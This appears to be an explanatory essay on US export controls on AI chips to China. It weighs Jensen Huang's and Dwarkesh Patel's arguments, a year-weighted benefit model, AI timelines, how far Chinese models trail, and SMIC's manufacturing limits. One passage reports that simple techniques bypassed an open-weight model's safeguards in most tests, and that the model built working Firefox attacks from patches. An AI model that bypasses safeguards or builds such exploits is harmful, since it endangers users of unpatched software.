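# The "we will lose anyway" premise in US-China technology competition and decisions about export controls

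## The chips, the controls and two claims about losing

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make them. It imposed the first broad restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), traces the policy partly to concern that AI chips could strengthen the computing and military capabilities of American adversaries.

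Americans debating export controls often predict that the United States will lose something whatever it does. Some argue that China will get the technology anyway, so restricting it is pointless (the futility claim). Others argue that American companies will lose the Chinese market anyway, so refusing to sell costs little (the lost-market claim). Whether either claim is true depends heavily on how companies make the chips and what export controls can restrict.

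### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Both mostly involve multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Data centres link thousands of accelerators, and their total calculating capacity is called "compute". A developer needs compute to train a model and more to run it for users, which is called inference. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) points out that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country with less compute can therefore produce a competitive model but still fall behind in how widely it can use one and how many experiments it can run.

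The Californian company Nvidia designs the leading accelerators, and other companies make them. Dwarkesh Patel described the process in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and another Taiwanese firm assembles the racks. TSMC prints the finest patterns using EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project note that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has ever managed to build EUV machines. ASML is not allowed to sell them to China.

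China's counterpart to Nvidia is Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the Ascend series of accelerators. China's counterpart to TSMC is SMIC, the country's most advanced chipmaker. SMIC works without EUV machines, and the AI Futures Project says its process has a lower yield (fewer working chips per wafer) and worse performance.

Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips. SMIC is at about 7 nanometres, while Nvidia is moving to 3 and then to 2 or 1.6, Patel said. Huang thinks people overstate the importance of this difference. By his figures, transistors improved by about 75% between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, while whole-system performance improved fiftyfold because Nvidia also reworked the architecture, networking and software.

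Memory matters because an accelerator cannot calculate while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says that China cannot yet make HBM at scale. Patel guessed that the newest kind has almost ten times the bandwidth of the older HBM2 available to Chinese firms. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can link more chips together to make up for the difference.

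Programmers have written much of the world's AI code around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another maker's chip takes work, though how much is disputed. Patel observed that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang answered that such a move takes a lot of effort, and that customers in the Middle East or the global south want models that run well out of the box. If Huang is right, CUDA might keep Chinese customers on Nvidia's chips even if their government is determined to move them off, but it probably won't if large developers can switch whenever they have reason to.

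### How a US export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending specified goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for chips and decides on licence applications.

The bureau decides which chips to control mainly by their performance. Its chief measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Exporters need a licence to ship chips above a set score to China. A chipmaker can get round a threshold by designing a weaker chip that falls just below it, but Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Chinese buyers would no longer accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles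 Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how officials review applications. They may start from refusal, which is called a "presumption of denial", or weigh each sale case by case. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one step below the company's best, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. President Trump had already announced that the government would take a 25% fee on such sales. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says the change covers chips at or below the level of the H200 and a comparable product from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, though denial is still likely for military, intelligence or surveillance uses. The bureau also required that the Chinese purchaser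 screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product.

Even then, a licence only permits a sale. In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products that Washington had approved, according to The Korea Times article *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. In November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

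Officials can also control exports by buyer. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled items to the foreign companies and institutions on the Entity List. The list covers only the firms it names, so an unlisted company can keep buying, and a listed one has a reason to set up another firm under a new name. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* describes a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, that would close this gap for chipmaking equipment by applying the controls to all of China.

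The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US chip controls furthest abroad. Under it, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use these, so Washington can stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making accelerators for Huawei, a Chinese one, even if no American firm is involved in the sale. Huawei reportedly got round the rule through shell companies, for which TSMC made two million of the chiplets used in Ascend processors, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the fraud.

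Export controls on chips limit how many China can buy, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how many it can make. The machine controls are easier to enforce. CSIS explains that the machines are built in small lots and are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas chips are made by the million and can be hidden by smugglers. It cites a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over $390 million worth of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Chinese developers can also use chips abroad without importing them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, cites reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

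The two restrictions also affect each other. When Washington withholds chips, Chinese chipmakers gain customers, but they may be unable to supply them if it withholds the chipmaking machines too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese factories could not produce even the small quantities they do now without foreign tools that the United States could control. Any claim that China "will get the chips anyway" therefore depends on an assumption about the machines, which people who make the claim often leave out.

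### Opposite policies from the same forecast

Set out in steps, the futility claim runs like this:

1. China will obtain the AI compute it wants whether or not American companies may sell it chips. It will make chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad, or link up larger numbers of weaker ones.
2. A restriction does good only if it leaves China with less compute than it would otherwise have, or with the same compute later.
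3. Therefore restricting chip sales does no good.
4. The restriction does cost American companies revenue, so Washington should lift it.

The lost-market claim starts from a similar forecast:

1. Chinese customers will move to domestic chips whether or not American companies may sell to them, because Beijing is committed to a self-reliance policy: a programme of subsidies, procurement rules and pressure on buyers to replace foreign technology.
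2. Refusing to sell costs American companies only the business they would otherwise have kept.
3. Therefore refusing costs little beyond a few years of sales.
4. Chips sold in those years would strengthen Chinese AI, so Washington should refuse.

Both arguments assume that China's chip industry will succeed. Suppose a control is worth having when its security benefit is larger than its commercial cost. The futility claim implies that the benefit is near zero, while the lost-market claim implies that the cost is near zero. A person who accepted both in full would have no reason to favor or oppose the control.

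Hardly anyone accepts both in full, because "anyway" doesn't specify when the loss would come or how large it would be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated the lost-market claim plainly in a blog post of January 2026, quoted in The Korea Times: "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another." He added that this would take China many years and that selling it chips would give it a big boost in the meantime. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer at Davos the same month that the United States was many years ahead in chipmaking. His argument assumes that China will eventually succeed, so the market will be lost, but slowly enough that withholding chips still makes a difference.

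CSIS makes a weaker version of the futility claim. It accepts that the controls briefly set China back and disrupted its chip industry, but calls them "at best a short-term palliative". This view puts *B* above zero for a while and leads to a different recommendation, public money for American chip research and manufacturing, with the controls as a supplement.

Two other arguments are easy to confuse with these. Nvidia and AMD say that tighter controls risk accelerating China's effort to build a fully domestic chip industry, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). That would make *B* negative, which is a stronger claim than futility and needs its own evidence. Many people also support controls without predicting that Nvidia will lose China. In the remarks quoted in the same article, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor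 of a bill to block sales of the better chips, argued from the American lead in computing power and did not mention what would happen to the Chinese market.

### The "loser premise"

The phrase "we will lose anyway" comes from Patel's April 2026 interview with Huang. By ChinaTalk's count, Huang had by then appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the October 2022 controls, and almost none of the hosts had raised chips and China. Patel spent more than half an hour on it. He said at the start that he did not know whether selling chips to China was right and that he would argue the opposite side from Huang.

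Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. He said that some estimates gave China a tenth of America's computing power, so American laboratories reached such models first and defenders had time to repair their systems before a Chinese laboratory could catch up. He added that quantity mattered too, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered that the compute used for Mythos was already abundant in China. He said the country had spare electricity and could combine four or ten times as many 7-nanometre chips. Patel said Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and Huang replied that the Chinese simply use twice as many.

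Patel then asked how selling chips now would help America win in the long run. He said Tesla had sold very good electric cars in China for years, and Apple very good phones, but neither had locked the country into its products. Chinese manufacturers had come to dominate both markets.

Patel had argued that sales do not create dependence, which could be true even if Nvidia sold well in China for another decade. Huang heard this as a forecast of defeat, which Patel had not quite made. He restated it as the premise that even if Nvidia competed in China, "we're going to lose that market anyways", and said "That loser attitude, that loser premise makes no sense to me." But his paraphrase is almost word for word the first premise of the lost-market claim, and he had a substantive reason for rejecting it. He argued that computing platforms are harder to switch than car brands, as the long lives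 of the x86 and ARM processor families show, and that half the world's AI developers are in China. He allowed that Nvidia might still fail there: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"

A few minutes later Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which the United States does not ship to its rivals even though it has peaceful uses. Huang rejected the comparison: "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." His reply comes close to the futility claim. Patel asked why, in that case, Chinese companies were buying from Nvidia. Huang said Nvidia's chips were better, and pointed out that Huawei had just had a record year while Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese share.

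Patel said he was confused. Huang seemed to hold that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were far better, and also that the Chinese would do exactly the same things without Nvidia. Patel asked how both could be true, and Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

Huang's answer accurately describes what customers do: they buy Nvidia when they can and Huawei when they must. But it doesn't address how much AI they get in each case, which is what Patel was asking and what determines whether the two statements are consistent. Patel tried once more, saying that a better chip means more compute and more compute means a better model. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. He then conceded that selling chips would of course give China compute, but asked "So what?", arguing that America would gain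 from having the world's developers work on its technology. ChinaTalk thought that Patel won on substance and that Huang stretched the truth most about how many chips China's factories could make.

### Who argues what, and for what stakes

Huang makes the futility claim on behalf of Nvidia, the company with the most to sell. The Los Angeles Times reported that he said in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, and The Korea Times reported that he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. AMD would also gain from open sales. Huang's position has changed little. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and the most of them.

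Chinese officials and state media also call the controls futile, but Anthropic suspects they are trying to influence Washington. It cites the executives of Chinese AI labs as counterevidence, because they complain that they are short of compute.

Anthropic's interest is just as plain, because it competes with those laboratories and every accelerator they cannot buy slows them down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, spoke of ensuring that American developers of frontier models "remain dominant". In an essay quoted at length in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei opposes selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Huang complained to Patel that such a policy would give up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company", evidently meaning Anthropic. Semafor notes that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic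 does well and would also profit from selling chips to Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

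## What follows if the rival will get there eventually

Even if Chinese factories will one day make all the advanced AI chips that China wants, withholding American chips might still be worthwhile if it left China with less compute during the years when compute mattered most. It might also be counterproductive, if China ended up with more compute in those years. People who conclude that controls are pointless because China will get there eventually therefore need a further premise about timing, which they usually don't give.

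### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Critics of export controls often run several separate objections together. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished three kinds of objection in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a history of arguments against social reform. A futility argument holds that the reform will change nothing, a perversity argument that it will do the opposite of what its supporters want, and a jeopardy argument that it will damage something else of value. Opponents of welfare spending, for example, have argued that the money never reaches the poor, that it makes more people poor, and that it endangers liberty.

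The futility and perversity arguments conflict, as Hirschman noticed. People who argue perversity think a small push sets off a large reaction in society, while people who argue futility think society hardly changes. If chip controls have no effect on how much compute China gets, they can't also be increasing it. The jeopardy argument is compatible with either, because Nvidia could lose its Chinese revenue whatever happens to Chinese AI.

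Huang made all three arguments to Patel in under forty minutes. He first argued futility, calling the idea that China would lack AI chips "completely nonsense". He then argued jeopardy, comparing the controls to policies that he blamed for driving the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. Near the end he argued perversity, saying that forcing Nvidia out had "accelerated" China's chip industry.

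On a charitable reading, Huang's futility and perversity claims are compatible. He may mean that China already has enough compute for anything Washington fears, so the controls add no security, and that they meanwhile help Huawei take business from Nvidia. The futility would then concern Chinese AI and the perversity would concern the Chinese chip industry. But this reading depends entirely on China already having enough compute. If more would still make Chinese AI more dangerous, the controls do affect security, and somebody has to estimate by how much.

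### What a delay is worth

The estimate compares two possible futures. Let N(t) be the compute China would have in year t with no control, and C(t) the compute it has with one. Let w(t) be how much each unit of Chinese compute matters to American security in that year. The benefit of the control is

B = Σ w(t) × [N(t) − C(t)]

where Σ means adding up the results for every year. Subtracting the cost to American sellers gives the control's net value, though this requires putting a price on security.

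The control is futile if N and C are the same every year, or if they differ only in years when w is zero. It backfires if the paths cross, so that China ends up with more compute than it would otherwise have had, and the later years are weighted heavily enough for those losses to outweigh the early gains. "China will get there eventually" is a forecast that C(t) will reach some high level at some date, which doesn't determine how far C will be below N until then.

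The numbers in this example are invented:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: compute without the control | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| C: compute with the control | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | |
| Gap (N − C) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Early years matter more | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +8 |
| Late years matter more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

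Chinese companies lose two units of compute at first. They spend the money that would have gone to Nvidia on domestic chips instead, catch up in year 4 and finish two units ahead. People who agree on all of this could still disagree about the policy, because its benefit is +8 if the early years matter more and −3 if the late years matter more. If the first four years each have a weight of 1, the control backfires when the last two each have a weight above about 1.7.

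Someone who is unsure about the weights can average over the two cases. If the early-weighted case has probability p and the late-weighted case has probability 1 − p, the expected benefit is 8p − 3(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 3/11, or about 27%. Before counting the seller's costs, a person could therefore support this control while thinking it will probably backfire. With other numbers, the break-even point could be much higher.

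If controls on chipmaking machines kept Chinese factories from overtaking, so that C ended at 7 and 8 instead of 8 and 10, the last two gaps would be zero and the benefit would be positive under all three sets of weights. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, observes that hardly anyone disputes the machine controls. He thinks their success is the only reason there is a debate about chips.

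A delay also matters more when compute is growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. A country that followed the same curve nine months late would always be adding half as much capacity as it would have without the delay.

### The argument from Claude Mythos

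Patel weighted the early years heavily because Claude Mythos Preview gave American defenders time to repair their systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls such a lead "preparation time" in its 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Events since then partly support him. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months, until the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, which is also good at building complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got round its safeguards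 between 64% and 100% of the time.

After a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. Software makers often publish a fix some time before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 try this on Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not replicate the result with Chrome. Five months is probably enough for a company that installs updates the day they arrive, but it may be far too short for the owner of an old router.

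In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that nobody could keep such abilities limited to benign users any longer, and he agreed. He was claiming that it is futile to try to contain the hacking ability itself. That forecast may well be right, but a head start can be useful even if everyone knows it will end.

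The open release weakens Patel's point about the number of automated hackers. Controls on China's compute may limit how many the Chinese state can run, but a criminal elsewhere can download the same model and rent computers to run it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the model's previous version, and roughly $85 with comparable American models.

Patel conceded that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone. "But there are these few critical years," he said, meaning the next few, when models would become capable of serious cyberattacks. Huang replied that in that case the world's AI models should run on American technology during those years. When Patel asked how that would stop an attack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". Patel's concern was how much compute China has, and Huang had responded by talking about who supplies it. An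 attack does the same damage whether it runs on Nvidia's chips or Huawei's, and selling China more chips would add to the compute available for it.

Huang also wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Mowshowitz supports such talks but asks how anyone would verify the promise once China had the capability. He mostly doesn't take Huang's side, although he discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, which give him some financial reason to do so.

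### Thresholds and the next chip

Huang's main answer to the Mythos argument was that China already had more than enough compute to build a model like Mythos. He said 7-nanometre chips were roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which developers had used to train most of today's models.

If a dangerous model requires a threshold amount of compute, compute above that threshold makes no difference to security. Suppose the threshold is 3 units, and China has 5 with the controls and 8 without them. Then w is zero for the extra 3 units. Patel denied that his argument involved a threshold and said "any marginal compute is helpful", because a developer with more compute can train a better model.

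Huang was at least partly right about Mythos. Judging by GLM-5.3, a Chinese developer could come close to that level with the compute it could get. But American developers have since released stronger models, and each new dangerous ability is likely to have its own threshold. If there are many such thresholds, extra compute remains useful because it brings the next one closer. Huang's answer works only if Mythos-level hacking is about the last ability Washington should worry about, and he gave no reason to think it is.

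His evidence that China has plenty of chips was also weak. He said China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, that category includes the chips in car engines and washing machines, which cannot train an AI model. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies would have to pool their AI chips more than any American lab does, which is hard because they compete fiercely.

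Estimates of China's total AI compute vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source and put the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. A separate calculation based on what Chinese models would need gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the current total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian). Huang told Patel that the United States had a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else. Epoch AI estimates from import data that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a much smaller ratio than Huang's.

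Huang's point about China's spare electricity supports Patel's argument more than Huang's. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the work, puts the centre's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. It identifies chips, not electricity, as the bottleneck for Chinese data centres. A country with spare power and too few chips can use each imported chip immediately. As Patel said, "the more chips you give them, the more compute they'd have."

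Huang had a better reply when he asked Patel to acknowledge that every additional sale benefits the American technology industry. The question then becomes whether the harm to security from each additional sale outweighs the commercial benefit. Patel wouldn't concede even that benefit if the chips would be used to train or run models capable of cyberattacks.

Huang also objected that Patel's logic would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. It does apply to them, but to different degrees. A dollar's worth of AI accelerators adds far more to a country's ability to train large models than a dollar's worth of laptop processors, so Washington can control the accelerators without controlling all electronics.

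### Short and long AI timelines

How much the next few years matter depends partly on when AI will have its largest effects. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, calls this timing the fundamental question. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, the controls could limit China's ability to use it on a large scale. If it takes a decade or more, China may be able to make its own chips by then, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and hastened China's independence. These two scenarios correspond to the early-weighted and late-weighted rows of the example.

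The centre named Amodei as the leading voice for short timelines because he expected "super powerful AI" as soon as 2026 or 2027. It contrasted him with Ben Thompson, author of the technology newsletter Stratechery, who doubted that the controls would remain effective for a decade or longer.

Progress in 2026 has supported the shorter timelines, at least for hacking. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). General ability has also risen quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released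 in November, set a record on Epoch AI's index of overall capability and scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

The case for long timelines depends more on how slowly people adopt a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and institutions change slowly however fast the models improve. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. If AI follows the same course, much of the economic value of compute will come in the 2030s or later, when a larger Chinese chip industry could matter more than a few years of shortage now.

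Both views could be right about different uses. A hacker can use a capable model without reorganising a factory or retraining an army, so the danger begins almost as soon as the model is available. Industrial and many military benefits will probably come later. The early years would then matter most for cyberattacks and the later years for economic strength, a difference that a single judgement about "timelines" would obscure.

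Mowshowitz argues that the controls make sense even if AI remains an ordinary technology. Compute would still contribute to productivity and national security, and while Nvidia cannot meet demand, every chip it makes for China is one an American customer doesn't get. This is a fair point about the weights, since the hypothetical control had a small benefit when every year counted equally. But it doesn't rule out the crossing. If restrictions speed up Chinese industry enough, a patient policymaker would still want to avoid them.

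Supporters of controls also have a timing problem, because they rarely say how much of a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian discusses an essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. On this view, a lead also lets American developers take precautions without falling behind. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people call for stricter controls on these grounds and asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None seemed to have a clear answer. If the critical years are always the next few, the late-weighted row never applies, and no outcome could count against the policy.

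### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are behind American ones, as we would expect if the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, which is how long ago the leading models first reached a given model's score. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This comparison roughly tracks the national gap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

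On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind on a general index of capability. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because the model stayed the same. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

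Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI had earlier found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short, separate tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack.

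The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be training towards the questions they can see, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, a review of that earlier model, Mowshowitz also suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

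Mowshowitz added that the gap was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now". On AISI's figures, if the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a lead of 6.5 months means handling tasks about 1.8 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lead means handling tasks about 2.6 times as long. The gap in ability can therefore widen even as the lead in months shrinks.

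These figures compare Chinese models with American ones, so they don't directly measure what the controls have achieved. That would require comparing China as it is with China as it would have been without the controls. Some of the American lead would surely exist anyway, because American companies invest far more. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest ones would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment site.

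The lag may also understate how much the controls have reduced China's compute. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of its ability without matching its compute. Heffernan reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress that the American advantage in training compute is about sixteenfold. If the estimate is right, this advantage alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, but distillation from American models cuts the lead to about 6.5. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that its developers distill American models aggressively and maliciously.

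Chinese developers still depend on American chips. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027, through legal imports, smuggling and computers rented abroad. The institute wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to emphasise this dependence. But if the figure is even roughly right, the quality of Chinese models is poor evidence that China can do without American chips, because developers used those chips to build many of the models.

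The lag also compares only the best models. It doesn't measure how many copies of them China can run, which was half of Patel's argument.

### Whether Huang's two statements are consistent

Huang claims that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China can do without them. These claims can be reconciled, but each way of doing so weakens the case for selling China the chips.

"Better" might mean cheaper and easier to use. Chinese companies would then prefer Nvidia's chips, but could get the same results with Huawei's by using more chips, electricity and engineers. This works only if Huawei can supply the extra chips. By Patel's comparison, replacing a million Nvidia H200s would take two to three million Huawei 910Cs beyond those Huawei would have sold anyway. If Huawei already sells all the chips it can get made, Chinese developers without H200s will have less compute.

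Smith asks why AI companies pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips if many older chips wired together work as well. By not selling Nvidia's chips to China, the United States keeps to itself whatever advantage those companies are paying for. Huang's partial answer is that American data centres are short of electricity and so will pay heavily for efficient chips, while China has power to spare. But Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips too, and Huang himself described their researchers as "limited in compute" when he praised their clever algorithms. Smith thinks this more or less invalidates the claim that China has all it needs.

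The two statements could also refer to different times, with Nvidia's chips better now and China able to do without them later. They would then be consistent, but they would imply that withholding chips now reduces China's compute for a while, which is the argument for controls. Nvidia would also have no obvious way to win later, when its chips are no longer better. It would need Chinese programmers to be so used to CUDA that they stayed with it anyway.

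Lock-in of this kind is hard to reconcile with the futility claim. Mowshowitz lists several points on which Huang tries to have it both ways, including whether developers can switch between chips. If switching is hard, the controls slow Chinese developers down by cutting off Nvidia's chips. If switching is easy, the controls matter less, but selling chips does little to keep China on American technology.

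Huang can answer this objection if switching to Huawei's chips is difficult only at first. Chinese developers would lose perhaps a year or two moving their code, and would then have no reason to return to American chips. The United States would have delayed them briefly but permanently lost its influence over them. This is probably the strongest version of Huang's position, though it requires accepting that the controls work for a time.

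## How soon China can make advanced AI chips in quantity

How long export controls can keep China short of compute depends on how many AI chips its own factories can make, and when. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year, so manufacturing is now a bigger obstacle than design. Each Ascend accelerator needs processors, which SMIC makes, and fast memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make. Whichever is scarcer limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish.

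### Printing processors without EUV

SMIC uses an older technique called deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In the most advanced version, immersion DUV, a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer sharpens the image. This still can't print the finest patterns in one step, so SMIC splits each pattern into several simpler ones and prints them one after another.

Using several DUV exposures in place of one EUV exposure gets expensive quickly. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that four or more cost more. Each exposure also has to line up with everything already on the wafer, so small errors accumulate. Designers can leave more room for error, but that makes the chips bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Production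 also takes longer at SMIC than at TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Huawei Ascend chips, while TSMC takes roughly three months for similar chips.

SMIC has still taken DUV further than many people expected. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip generation, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this lead through 2030.

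Defects are a bigger problem for large chips than for small ones. If D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A with no defects is roughly e^(−DA). Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 1.37 square centimetres. If 70% of these work, D is about 0.26, and only 12% of chips measuring 8 square centimetres would work.

This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 accelerator is rated slower than its 2025 one. The 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them before it discovered the shell companies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or no 910Cs. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each.

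SMIC seems to have enough production lines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 study by a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. The same lines also make phone chips and chips for Huawei's rivals, such as Cambricon, which aimed to make half a million accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even so, Huang was roughly right when he told Patel that China has "plenty of logic", meaning processors.

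### The memory shortage

Huang also said that China has plenty of HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. In April 2026 China did have some, but was using up a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

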